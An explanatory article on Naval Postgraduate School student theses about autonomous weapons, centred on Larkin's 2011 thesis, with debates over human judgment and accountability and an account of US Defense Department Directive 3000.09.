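# Naval Postgraduate School theses on autonomous weapons, human judgment and trust

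## The school, its student theses and the archive

The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California, is a US Navy command and graduate university. Founded in 1909, it awards master's and doctoral degrees in subjects the armed forces need. Its students, most of them serving officers, usually write a thesis to finish their degrees, and the school's library makes most theses freely available online. Some are about when a machine may use lethal force, how much human judgment an attack requires, and when people should trust an autonomous system.

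An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is designed to engage only targets an operator has selected. The people who write about these weapons at NPS may later operate them, buy them or command units that carry them, which is much of the reason to read their work.

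The Naval Postgraduate School enrolls officers from every US uniformed service, foreign officers and civilians, and employees of federal, state and local government, plus a few defense contractors and enlisted personnel, according to its catalog page *The Institution*. The school's *NPS Fact Sheet* (2025) puts enrollment at 2,479, including 1,867 master's students. Of the 181 people who graduated in March 2026, 72 came from the Navy, 26 from the Marine Corps, 17 from the Army, six from the Air Force and one from the Space Force. Another 34 were officers from 22 other countries and 25 were civilians, according to the school's *Chief of Naval Personnel Addresses NPS' 2026 Winter Quarter Graduates* (2026). NPS thesis writers can therefore come from outside the Navy and the United States.

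### How a thesis comes about

Each department sets its own thesis procedure. In National Security Affairs, students have to find their own advisors. A student first gets one faculty member to approve a research question, usually in the second quarter of study, and spends the next quarter on a proposal that two advisors and the academic associate for the student's curriculum must approve. The thesis is normally 15,000 to 20,000 words long. Both advisors, and then the department's associate chair for research, must approve it. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Thesis Information* also requires students who want to survey, interview or observe people to first get clearance from an institutional review board, a committee that protects research subjects. This rule is relevant to the experiments on trust.

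The Computer Science department asks for validated results on a problem relevant to the Defense Department, the Navy or the student's sponsor. Under the Naval Postgraduate School's *CS Department Thesis Policy*, students choose their own topic, but a supervisor may limit the options of a student who works on a research grant, and an outside agency may do the same for a student it sponsors. Every thesis in the department must also have a section on how the research benefits the Navy, the Defense Department or another stakeholder, which slightly encourages students to find a use for what they build. The school-wide rules in *5.2 Master's Degrees* allow two or more students to write a thesis together, but departments can refuse, and National Security Affairs does.

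Larkin, a Navy lieutenant taking a management degree, gave a fairly full account of the help behind *Brave New Warfare* (2011), a thesis on autonomy in armed drones. George Lucas, one of the two advisors, helped develop the proposal, as did the NPS professor John Arquilla and the director of the campus robotics consortium. Such help is ordinary in graduate work, but it means that two theses with the same advisor are not quite independent opinions.

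Once a draft is far enough along, it goes to the Thesis Processing Office, which publishes the final version. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Thesis Processing Office*, staff check the template, grammar, citations and approvals, and run public-release drafts through plagiarism software. The advisors and department chair judge the content and, according to the school's *Timeline*, sign a release form near the end of the process. Faculty also choose the distribution statement, the line on the cover that sets who may read the work.

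"Approved for public release" on that cover means that anyone may read the thesis, not that the Navy agrees with it. The form at the front of Larkin's thesis includes a disclaimer that the views are the author's and "do not reflect the official policy or position" of the Defense Department or the US government.

A thesis is therefore good evidence of how one officer reasoned, and with which sources and teachers. If the student ran an experiment, the thesis is also evidence of what happened to the participants, as far as the method allows. US policy is set out in directives and manuals, not in theses. Theses also can't show what officers in general believe, because the students weren't selected as a sample of officers. They chose their topics or had a sponsor choose for them, and an officer who volunteers to spend months studying armed robots may well hold stronger views than other officers.

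### Calhoun and the theses outside it

The public theses are in Calhoun, the school's online archive. The Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Theses* dates the public collection from 1923. Calhoun also holds faculty articles, technical reports, course catalogs and videos, so its total size doesn't show how many theses it has. CORE's *Naval Postgraduate School*, a listing in an index of open research, had 71,133 items of all kinds.

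Under the policies in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Calhoun*, librarians add material and check the catalog entries but do not vet the validity of the content. This matters less for a thesis than it might seem, since advisors have already read it, but being in the archive adds no further approval. The school may withdraw a document over plagiarism, personal data or national security, or because it "no longer supports the research or educational mission". A short notice then replaces the document. On one record that the school has emptied, the notice gives no reason.

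The Naval Postgraduate School has published compilations of abstracts by graduating class. *Compilation of Abstracts, June 2016* (2016) covers that class's unrestricted theses, dissertations and project reports, grouped by degree. It lists a thesis on controlling robot swarms under applied physics and one on how ground commanders make decisions in volatile situations under defense analysis. Autonomous weapons have no heading of their own, so any count of theses on the subject would depend heavily on the choice of keywords.

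About 85 percent of theses are publicly releasable, 12 percent are controlled but unclassified, and 3 percent are classified, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Thesis Processing Office*. Calhoun takes only works that the school has cleared for unlimited distribution. Controlled theses from 2001 onward are in a separate collection, open only to current members of the school who are US citizens and either serve in the military or work for the federal government as employees or contractors. For restricted work, the 2016 compilation refers readers to the school's site on SIPRNet, a classified military network, and to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's research library.

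Those percentages cover all subjects. The restricted share could well be higher for weapons, since faculty would tend to restrict a thesis that examines a particular system's weaknesses or describes how a unit would use it. The public record therefore probably leans toward ethics, law and laboratory experiments, and students may have written theses on operational questions that don't appear in it.

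### Papers from other military schools

Several other schools produce student papers on the same subject, and they are easy to mix up. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 35-page paper from the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, urges the United States to start using the advantages of autonomous weapons and to get ahead in writing doctrine for them. It has the same standard government form at the front as Larkin's thesis. The student bodies also overlap. Some of the December 2025 graduates in Monterey had also earned a certificate in joint military education through the Naval War College (Naval Postgraduate School, 2025), and Larkin thanks four War College professors.

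The Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, has its own master's thesis program. Students at the Air Force's staff and war colleges, which are part of Air University in Alabama, have also written about discrimination and command responsibility in autonomous weapons. The quickest way to identify an NPS thesis is by the "performing organization" box on the government form, which contains the school's name and Monterey.

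### Where students met these questions

In March 2011, the month of Larkin's thesis, NPS started the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER), an initiative of the Secretary of the Navy. Its motto begins "from technical to ethical", and ethics got some early attention. The annual report on its second year, *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* (Englehorn, 2012), describes a Pentagon seminar on the cultural, ethical and legal issues of unmanned systems. It also lists a Robo-Ethics Symposium in January 2012 and eight funded research projects, including one on building ethical constraints into mission planning for autonomous vehicles.

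Three years later the research looked more technical. *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* (Englehorn, 2015) lists 26 projects on topics such as drone swarms, underwater gliders and wireless charging, and none has an ethical question in its title. Ethics was part of the teaching, with a conference on the future of just war theory and a session on robot ethics.

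That session took place by video link on April 14, 2015. The Naval Postgraduate School (2015) reported that students and faculty from NPS and the US Naval Academy joined junior officers from the Navy's Third Fleet. Ray Buettner, then head of CRUSER, asked them whether a machine should be able to decide to kill, and what "decide" would mean. He thought the key might be where the human stands in relation to choosing the target and deciding to attack.

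This is usually described in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. In the drone strikes of around 2011 that Larkin describes, for example, a pilot in the United States could see the target, a regional commander was involved, and a local commander on the ground gave the pilot final authority to fire. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. A warship's Phalanx gun works roughly like this in automatic mode. Its radar detects an incoming missile, the gun fires, and a sailor at a console has only seconds to stop it. A person on the loop may therefore have real control over a slow engagement but very little over a fast one.

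Buettner also asked who should have "discrimination authority". Under the law of armed conflict, discrimination means that attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and aim only at the former. On camera, a farmer carrying an old rifle to guard sheep might look much the same as a fighter carrying one to an ambush, but only the fighter is a lawful target.

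If the target is lawful but civilians are nearby, the rule of proportionality then applies. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Bombing one parked supply truck when the blast would probably kill the family next door would very likely break the rule. If the truck were a rocket launcher about to fire on a city, the same risk might be acceptable. Sensors can't measure whether harm is excessive, so somebody has to weigh it against the military advantage, which is a different kind of thing. A good deal of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine could make that judgment, or whether people could make it beforehand.

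Governments were discussing a ban on lethal autonomous systems in Geneva at the time. Buettner saw no need for one and thought that existing law and Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, gave enough protection. Buettner also quoted the NPS professor Wayne Hughes, who said the basic error in the debate is "to think that we have choice", since a world with such weapons is coming anyway. That is a forecast about technology and rivals, and even if it is right, it doesn't settle whether a particular weapon is lawful.

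Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a more moral argument for such machines in a CRUSER-sponsored lecture at NPS. He said that machines, unlike soldiers, do not feel fear, hate or the wish for revenge, and that war has become too fast for people to react. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's account of the talk, *Ethical Behavior in Lethal Autonomous Systems Expert Lectures at NPS*, Arkin conceded that the systems would sometimes fail but said they would still be a success if they made fewer mistakes than people do. This test is clear but demanding, because it requires counting the mistakes of both people and machines under comparable conditions.

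Students heard the opposing case in a debate between Heather Roff, a visiting associate professor at the University of Denver, and the journalist Joshua Foust. They attended as part of an innovation workshop that CRUSER co-sponsored, according to the Naval Postgraduate School. Foust argued, much as Arkin does, that people make terrible decisions in war, so a machine that decides as well as a person should be welcome. Roff replied that soldiers also show mercy and empathy, and that a machine cannot turn the context and nuance of the law into ones and zeroes. Foust agreed that emotions can do good as well as harm, but he expected civilians to be better off on balance if revenge played no part in the decision.

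They also disagreed about blame. Roff argued that a human chain of command can answer for what it does, but that a lethal robot breaks the chain because the machine itself becomes the commander. "What would the machine be guilty of, algorithmic manslaughter?" Roff asked. Foust thought liability would matter less if armed forces made sure their systems performed at least as well as a soldier, and said no commander would want to deploy an unpredictable system: "it doesn't happen". Roff brought up the original M16 rifle, which was issued to troops with serious flaws. That example refutes Foust's claim, but it is little evidence of how often such weapons are deployed. Even a well-tested weapon will sometimes hit the wrong people, so Foust's answer reduces the problem of blame but doesn't eliminate it.

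Foust also argued that the line had already been crossed, saying that counter-mortar systems in Afghanistan worked out where a round had come from and fired back faster than any person could. Roff responded by distinguishing automated systems from autonomous ones, and focused on machines that would have to make complex moral judgments. The disagreement is partly about what "autonomous" means. A weapon that selects and engages targets without an operator is autonomous in the sense used here, even if it makes no decision that Roff would call a judgment.

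Students could hear a strong objection at NPS, but Arkin, Buettner and Foust all favored developing these systems to some degree, and CRUSER's purpose was to bring unmanned systems into naval use.

CRUSER was still active in 2026. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* lists 3,000 members, up from just over 2,500 in September 2015, and the Office of Naval Research funds the consortium. The NPS Foundation (2026), which supports the school, reported on February field experiments there with drones and ground robots. According to the Naval Postgraduate School (2026), nine students took their research to a large multinational exercise that summer, where one of them worked with uncrewed vessels in Hawaii.

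The robot ethics series is harder to trace. In March 2026, the events menu on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Tech Talks* page listed a monthly meeting, a workshop, a technical conference, field experiments and two competitions, but no ethics session. That is weak evidence that the series has ended, and it may just have moved into ordinary teaching. Carl Oros, as CRUSER's associate director, told the U.S. Navy that the research CRUSER sponsors extends to ethics, trust, law and policy, so a student interested in those subjects could still look there for support.

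## When officers think a machine may use lethal force

When Larkin finished *Brave New Warfare* in March 2011, the Navy had just flown the X-47B, an unmanned jet, for the first time. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 the following year, and Larkin thought it might be years before a US military aircraft flew a combat mission by itself. He wanted officers to argue about lethal autonomy while engineers were still designing the aircraft.

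Larkin asked how far military ethics and the law of armed conflict deal with machines that use lethal force on their own, and which uses of autonomous armed drones might be permissible. He also asked whether a person has to stay in the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. He used "autonomy" to mean that the drone itself decides to use lethal force, which the remotely piloted Predators and Reapers of the time did not do.

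Larkin's thesis reviews the law, recent commentary and just war theory (the long tradition of moral thought about when and how to fight), and it includes no experiment. He relied heavily on one book, Armin Krishnan's *Killer Robots* (2009), which he cites dozens of times, and took many of his recommendations from a 2010 conference on military ethics.

### Law and blame

Larkin concluded that no law or treaty dealt specifically with military robots and that the existing laws of war were "largely insufficient" for lethal autonomy. The second claim is probably too strong, because the rules of discrimination and proportionality bind an attacker whatever the weapon, and Larkin himself uses them to judge autonomous drones. Officers lacked guidance on how to apply those rules, though a 2007 Pentagon safety guide, which Larkin quotes, offered a little. Under the guide, an unmanned system needed two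 separate messages from "authorized entities" before it fired, and both should not come from the vehicle launching the weapon. A drone therefore could not authorize its own shot, but the wording doesn't clearly require a person to authorize it.

Larkin treats blame separately from the other arguments. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had raised much the same problem as Roff, and argued that the law forbids weapons if nobody can reasonably be held responsible for their misuse. Larkin considers no-fault liability, blaming the manufacturer and blaming the last person in the kill chain, and thinks none of them is enough. He rejects the last option on the fairly thin grounds that the person involved may be less responsible if software decides when and where to strike.

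Major Carlo Cordero disagreed in part. His Air University thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the End of Just War* (2018), places the moral obligation on the people who field and employ the weapons. This works well when a commander sends a drone over a village knowing that it confuses shepherds with fighters. The commander is to blame even though the machine picked the victim. It works less well if a thoroughly tested drone fails in a way nobody could have foreseen. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, as when a guided bomb goes astray because a part breaks. Anyone who accepts that for the bomb but not for the drone has to explain why a machine's choice requires someone to blame when a mechanical failure doesn't.

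### The case for and against autonomy

Larkin's first argument for autonomy is that it could save American lives. If a machine can do a dangerous job, it may be wrong to send a person. But a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so this is mostly an argument for unmanned aircraft. Autonomy adds protection only where remote control fails, for example when an enemy jams the signal. Larkin also concedes that saving soldiers this way might lead to more civilian deaths.

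The argument from cost and effectiveness applies to autonomy because one person can't approve every shot by a hundred drones. Larkin quotes an engineer who called keeping a man in the loop "a performance and cost killer" for large numbers of systems. The savings are uncertain because software that replaces the pilot doesn't refuel or repair the aircraft, and Larkin mentions in a footnote that a single Predator could need more than 150 support personnel. He also hopes that enemies would give up sooner if they could not kill Americans, and recalls the Iraqi soldiers who surrendered to Pioneer drones in 1991. Humans controlled those reconnaissance drones, so the episode is little evidence about autonomous weapons.

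Larkin quotes Hughes, who, like Arkin, saw a robot's lack of emotion as a strength. Larkin takes the point seriously but replies that it assumes the machine can discriminate between fighters and civilians. Software of the time could recognize the shape of an AK-47 but not who was carrying it, and a robot without emotion would still kill a shepherd it mistook for a fighter.

Larkin argues that autonomy could lower the threshold for war. If fighting is cheaper and kills fewer Americans, leaders will meet less resistance at home and may use force before they have exhausted diplomacy. This is plausible, but it also applies to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and Larkin doesn't examine any decisions to go to war. The argument is also in tension with his point about deterrence, because the low risk that might persuade an enemy to negotiate might also make Washington less willing to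 do so.

Larkin also worries that the technology could spread or fall into the wrong hands. Militants in Iraq had intercepted live video from Predators, and he imagines an enemy taking over an armed drone and striking anonymously, though intercepting video is much easier than taking control of an aircraft. He also reports Krishnan's reply that a drone is harder to hijack if it exchanges little data with its base. Autonomy may therefore reduce the risk of hijacking, but it doesn't stop a rival from copying the design.

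### Targeting equipment and targeting people

Larkin thinks the case for lethal autonomy depends on the setting. The most suitable is a sea battle like Midway in 1942, with two known fleets on open water. A land war between uniformed armies, like the Gulf War of 1991, might also be suitable if civilians were far enough away. Counterinsurgency is the least suitable, because the enemy hides among civilians and local people may see a robot as indiscriminate, or as a sign that the Americans are cowards. Larkin concludes that lethal autonomy works best against an enemy's "weapons systems and aircraft in highly scripted environments", and not against enemy personnel.

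But a fighter jet has a pilot in it, and thousands of sailors and airmen died at Midway. So Larkin must mean that a machine may aim at an aircraft, even if that kills the pilot, but not at a person. The distinction is real, because an attack on a jet succeeds even if the pilot ejects, while a drone that targets individual soldiers succeeds only when it hits one. The law of armed conflict also forbids shooting at someone who is parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

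But this difference doesn't fit well with Larkin's moral reasons. He appeals to Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means, and he says that the military can't hand its moral responsibility to machines. A pilot who fails to eject dies because a machine decided to fire, just as an infantryman would. If it is wrong for a machine to make that decision about the infantryman, it is hard to see why it would be acceptable for the pilot.

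A better argument for Larkin's line is that people can quickly stop being lawful targets. A soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, and the machine would have to detect this. A fighter jet or a radar changes its status less often. The argument would weaken if machines became good at recognizing surrender. Equipment can also be hard to identify. Larkin notes that firing the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile, at a target beyond the pilot's sight means assuming that no airliner is within range.

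A radar station near civilians poses a different kind of problem. Weapons that attack radars autonomously already exist. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Should Oppose the U.N.’s Attempt to Ban Autonomous Weapons* mentions one built to destroy radar stations. Suppose that one radar is on a bare ridge and an identical one is on the roof of an apartment building. A weapon that homes in on the signal would attack either one. Both are military equipment, but the attack on the roof could easily break the rule of proportionality. Somebody has to check for civilians before launch, and the area has to stay clear until the weapon strikes or ends its search. It may be reasonable to expect that for a missile that flies for ten minutes, but not for a drone that circles a town for six hours.

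The word "scripted" therefore matters more in Larkin's conclusion than the distinction between equipment and people. In a scripted setting, people can make the hard judgments in advance and expect them to hold. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* describes land mines similarly, as weapons for which a "human starts the loop" by choosing the trigger and the place. It argues that a smart mine, which tries to tell combatants from noncombatants, is less likely to hurt the wrong people than an ordinary mine. That comparison is reasonable, but mines also show how human judgment can go out of date, since a field that was empty of civilians during a battle may be farmland again while the mine is still armed.

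### The Missouri and the Stark

Larkin uses two incidents with the Phalanx gun to show that both automatic action and human control can go wrong. In 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett responded to a Silkworm missile launched by Iraq in the Persian Gulf and mistakenly hit the battleship USS Missouri. In 1987 an Iraqi missile struck USS Stark, whose Phalanx was not switched on. Larkin thinks the gun could easily have stopped the missile. He describes each incident in only a sentence or two, drawing on a reference website and an article in *Time*, so his account doesn't establish what either crew knew.

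The Missouri incident is awkward for Larkin's conclusion. The Phalanx was a defensive weapon in use at sea, close to the kind of setting he considers safest, and it still endangered a friendly crew. A person who had to approve each burst might have prevented the mistake, but might also have been too slow to stop a real missile. Blocking the gun in advance from firing toward friendly ships could be more practical.

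Larkin presents the Stark as an example of the problem with keeping a human in the loop, and quotes Krishnan's suggestion that full automation might be safer than "too much human intervention". The example doesn't quite fit, because the gun was off and nobody in Larkin's account looked at a proposed shot and refused it. The decision that mattered came earlier. The United States was not at war with Iraq in 1987, and a gun in automatic mode can endanger friendly ships and aircraft, so leaving it off may have looked sensible before the missile arrived.

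A rule to keep the Phalanx on at all times might have saved the Stark, but it would have made accidents like the one on the Missouri more likely. We can't tell from two incidents which risk is greater. Larkin's sounder and more modest conclusion is that the right human role depends on whether there is a war, where the ship or aircraft is, and what its rules of engagement allow. He wants commanders to be able to turn autonomous functions on and off, and to keep the exact rules secret so an enemy can't exploit them.

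### Moral disengagement

Larkin worries that even an autonomous weapon that hit only lawful targets would lead its users to moral disengagement, in which people stop feeling responsible for harm they help to cause. He begins with how longbows, artillery and bombers each moved the attacker further from the victim, and cites Dave Grossman, who wrote on the psychology of killing, for the claim that distance makes killing easier. Naval gunners and bomber crews could, in a phrase Grossman borrows from the historian Gwynne Dyer, "pretend they are not killing human beings".

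Autonomy would put a machine's judgment, as well as distance, between the operator and the strike. Larkin cites Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, who said that pilots under stress tend to believe what they are told about strike decisions. This is automation bias, and an operator who has it may stop asking whether a strike is right. Larkin thinks the effect could extend to the whole country, which might use force more readily because nobody at home feels responsible for the dead.

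The argument's weak point is its evidence, which comes from sailors, gunners and bomber crews who fired their weapons themselves. Larkin has no data on people who supervise autonomous weapons. Distance may also help, since a person in no danger has less reason to panic or take revenge. Larkin considers giving operators a more realistic view of the battlefield but admits they still would not share its risks.

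Operators might also feel more involved than Larkin expects. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Lieutenant Commander Jonathan Alexander (2025) writes about human-machine teams that combine machine precision with human awareness of the situation. He uses the term "moral enmeshment", which suggests that people become morally caught up in what their machines do. Both disengagement and enmeshment could happen, perhaps to different people in the same unit, and finding out would take studies of actual operators.

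Larkin's main remedy is for policymakers, officers and engineers to keep talking and to share responsibility for these weapons. He predicts that this "will avert any potential moral disengagement". He supports this by quoting Krishnan, who wrote that a main cause of moral disengagement is "the diffusion of responsibility". The quotation seems to count against the remedy, because sharing responsibility among more people tends to diffuse it.

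Suppose an engineer knows that a drone's cameras work poorly at dusk. The engineer assumes the purchasing office will restrict its use, the purchasing office assumes commanders will read the manual, and the commander assumes any drone the office bought can fly safely at dusk. All three have taken part in the conversation, but none of them has stopped the drone from flying at dusk. Sharing responsibility works only if each person has a definite duty. For example, the engineer could sign a statement of the conditions in which the drone is reliable, and the commander could be responsible for launching it outside them. Larkin may well have meant something like this, since he wants everyone involved to think about ethics, but he doesn't say who would be responsible for what.

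Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, says explicitly that the moral burden must stay entirely with the people who decide when and how to use force. Filler adds that a commander can also do wrong by refusing to use AI if it would reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces. Larkin had raised the same possibility about cost-effective drones.

### People in the kill chain

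On the third question, Larkin argues that people must keep at least "executive oversight" of the kill chain, particularly when aircraft support troops in irregular war. He reasons that troops on the ground often have last-minute information that changes a commander's decision to strike.

Larkin is less clear about what the overseer would do. He writes that a person will still be needed "in the loop" to decide whether killing is permissible. He also recommends a "failsafe" control that would let an operator stop a strike, for example if the drone had mistaken a children's soccer field for a target. If the operator is distracted, a drone that needs approval holds fire, but one that fires unless stopped would fire on the children. The failsafe also needs a working data link, and having few links was supposed to make the drone hard to hijack.

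The thesis is more cautious than its abstract suggests. Larkin says the permissible uses would probably include defensive ones and "semi-autonomous scripted offensive uses" that keep some human control. If a person chooses each target, those offensive weapons are not autonomous in the sense used here. Larkin also repeats the ethics conference's advice that early strike missions use nonlethal weapons, stay in areas with only combatants and have the drone request permission. He is comfortable with automating takeoffs, landings and mine clearing.

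In the last pages, Larkin suggests that there "may be" something in a human being that the military profession can't replace, and that the profession should not hand the decision to kill to machines until it has resolved the question. A few lines later he says outright that "we cannot transfer this responsibility". The first claim is a reason to wait that better machines might eventually remove, but if the second is right, no improvement in accuracy would justify giving machines the decision.

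### Later answers

NPS researchers have since challenged the technical part of Larkin's caution. Their project on ethical control of unmanned systems, which grew out of CRUSER, set out to show that no technological limitation prevents people from applying to robots the kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans, including in lethal scenarios. They have tested missions in simulation. Some constraints are easy to write down, such as a ban on firing inside a marked area, but "Do not cause excessive harm" is much harder because somebody has to decide what is excessive. The project could succeed completely with the easy constraints without answering Larkin's moral objection.

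Officers at other military schools have also taken up Larkin's question. Army Major Jonathan Batt's thesis for the Army's Master of Military Art and Science degree, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Professional Military Ethic*, considers which operations are ethically suited to lethal autonomy. Like Larkin, he looks for limits on use instead of a single answer for every weapon.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a Naval War College paper subtitled "Take the Human Out of the Loop", disagrees with Larkin. It rejects the objections that such weapons make it easier to go to war, violate human dignity and are open to hacking, and it supports adopting them mainly on the grounds that they will save lives. Larkin accepts that they might save American lives, so the disagreement is partly about how to weigh dignity. Saving enough lives could outweigh dignity if it is one consideration among several, but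 not if it is an absolute limit. There is also a factual question about whose lives the weapons would save, since Larkin feared that making soldiers safer might endanger civilians.

The most recent argument for human judgment comes from outside NPS. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an October article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Ramos's Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. The snipers and the machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

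Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he opposes letting it make the decision. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers have to infer which from context and behavior. Larkin had drawn nearly the same boundary fifteen years earlier. Ramos bases his on how cluttered the setting is, and doesn't need the distinction between equipment and people that caused Larkin trouble.

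The battle is weak evidence that people judge better than machines, since every human report suggested the wrong conclusion and a person made the wrong decision. An error by a tired platoon leader also can't establish Ramos's claim that AI "structurally cannot replace" human judgment in close combat, which is a prediction about machines. A fairer test would give the same ambiguous scenes to soldiers, to machines and to soldiers with machine advice, and count the mistakes. The story is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. A machine couldn't have accepted responsibility in any way that matters, but an officer who had chosen to send the machine could have.

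## Directive 3000.09, human judgment and command

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, twenty months after Larkin finished his thesis, and reissued it in 2023. Under the directive, the US military may develop and use autonomous weapons that meet its standards for design, testing and legal review, and senior officials must approve the more controversial kinds. Some people mistakenly believe that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every shot.

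A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people in the Pentagon mistakenly thought it prohibited autonomous weapons, while advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them. According to Lawfare, some department leaders saw the directive's extra review as a bureaucratic barrier. If program managers avoid the review because they expect it to go badly, the requirement can have much the same effect as a ban.

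### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact, but an operator has to choose the individual target or a "specific target group".

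A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If a pilot fires homing missiles at four tanks on a road, the missiles are semi-autonomous. A drone programmed to destroy any tank of that model within 20 miles is autonomous, because nobody has chosen the particular tanks.

Missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that when the seeker switches on, it will find only the targets the operator chose. The category can therefore depend on how people use a weapon as well as on its software. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, or mines.

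### Human judgment and testing

The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department doesn't define "appropriate". Because the rule covers commanders, some of the judgment can come before launch, when a commander decides whether, where and for how long to use the weapon.

Other requirements make this a little more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment and follow the law of war.

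Testers have to try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behavior nobody anticipated. Changes to the system after its first operational tests require more testing, and changes in its surroundings may too. For example, a drone boat that worked well on the open ocean might need new tests before the Navy sends it into a strait full of fishing boats.

The department wants to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and says this doesn't mean minimizing risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, and the directive doesn't include Arkin's test of whether the machine makes fewer mistakes than people.

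### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. If engineers later make substantial changes to the algorithms or the set of targets, the weapon may need a new review.

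The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review if they have no autonomous mode. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed uncrewed vehicles, as long as they select only "materiel" (equipment such as incoming missiles) as targets. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use nonlethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar. The rules on human judgment, testing and legal review still apply to all these weapons.

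The department therefore distinguishes between equipment and people, as Larkin did, but for a narrower purpose. A defensive gun that selects people as targets loses the exemption and has to go through senior review, but it isn't banned.

### What changed in 2023

Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, the department's own announcement, reported that the core of the policy was unchanged. It was still the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Scharre had led the group that drafted the original. A comparison with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) shows several differences:

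| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant conditions |
| Specific target group | No definition | A particular group, not a type of target |
| AI | No separate rules | Extra testing and the department's AI ethical principles |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those protecting staffed bases and crewed vehicles | Also those protecting deployed uncrewed vehicles |
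| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not start selecting its own targets | No separate rule |
| Waiver for urgent military need | Covers the senior review but not the legal review | Covers the senior review, with no stated exception |

The last two changes may have little practical effect, although they look like weaker safeguards. A drone that is meant to select its own targets when it loses its link has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review under the 2023 text, and the 2012 exemption wouldn't have covered it either. The waiver doesn't cover the part of the directive that separately requires the services to review the legality of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire.

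The 2023 text also replaces "human operator" with "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't allow for a machine operator.

### Two standards applied to three weapons

The rival standard in the international debate is "meaningful human control", which people usually apply to individual attacks. On a common reading, someone must have enough knowledge, time and power to make a real decision about each attack. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the Army War College, Deveraux (2026) describes it slightly differently, as human involvement throughout the kill chain. He
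 calls appropriate human judgment "more permissive". Delegates to the UN talks have complained that both terms are vague. There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

A remotely piloted aircraft can meet both standards, for example when the pilot studies a truck on the screen, decides that it is a lawful target and fires. But if software suggests 40 targets in an hour and the pilot accepts them all without looking, the pilot exercises hardly any judgment or control, even though the aircraft is still formally semi-autonomous.

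A ship's automatic defensive gun is autonomous under the directive, but it is exempt from senior review if a sailor supervises it and it fires only at missiles and other equipment. The captain exercises judgment mainly by deciding when to turn on automatic mode, which has to take nearby friendly ships into account, as the Missouri incident showed. Whether the sailor has meaningful control over each burst is debatable, since the sailor has only a few seconds, enough to press a button but not to investigate. A supporter of the stricter standard could still accept the gun because its targets, range and time of use are so limited.

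The two standards are most likely to lead to different conclusions about a drone sent to attack any emitting radar in a set area. The drone is autonomous, because "any radar" is a class of targets, and it needs senior approval because it is used offensively. A commander might exercise appropriate judgment by choosing an area without civilians, limiting the search to half an hour and making sure no friendly radar is switched on there. Someone who wants meaningful control over every attack could still object that nobody knows which radar the drone is about to hit, or what is next to it. If an operator had to choose the radar from a picture before the drone could attack, the drone would be semi-autonomous and this objection would mostly disappear, but an enemy could then stop the attack by jamming the link.

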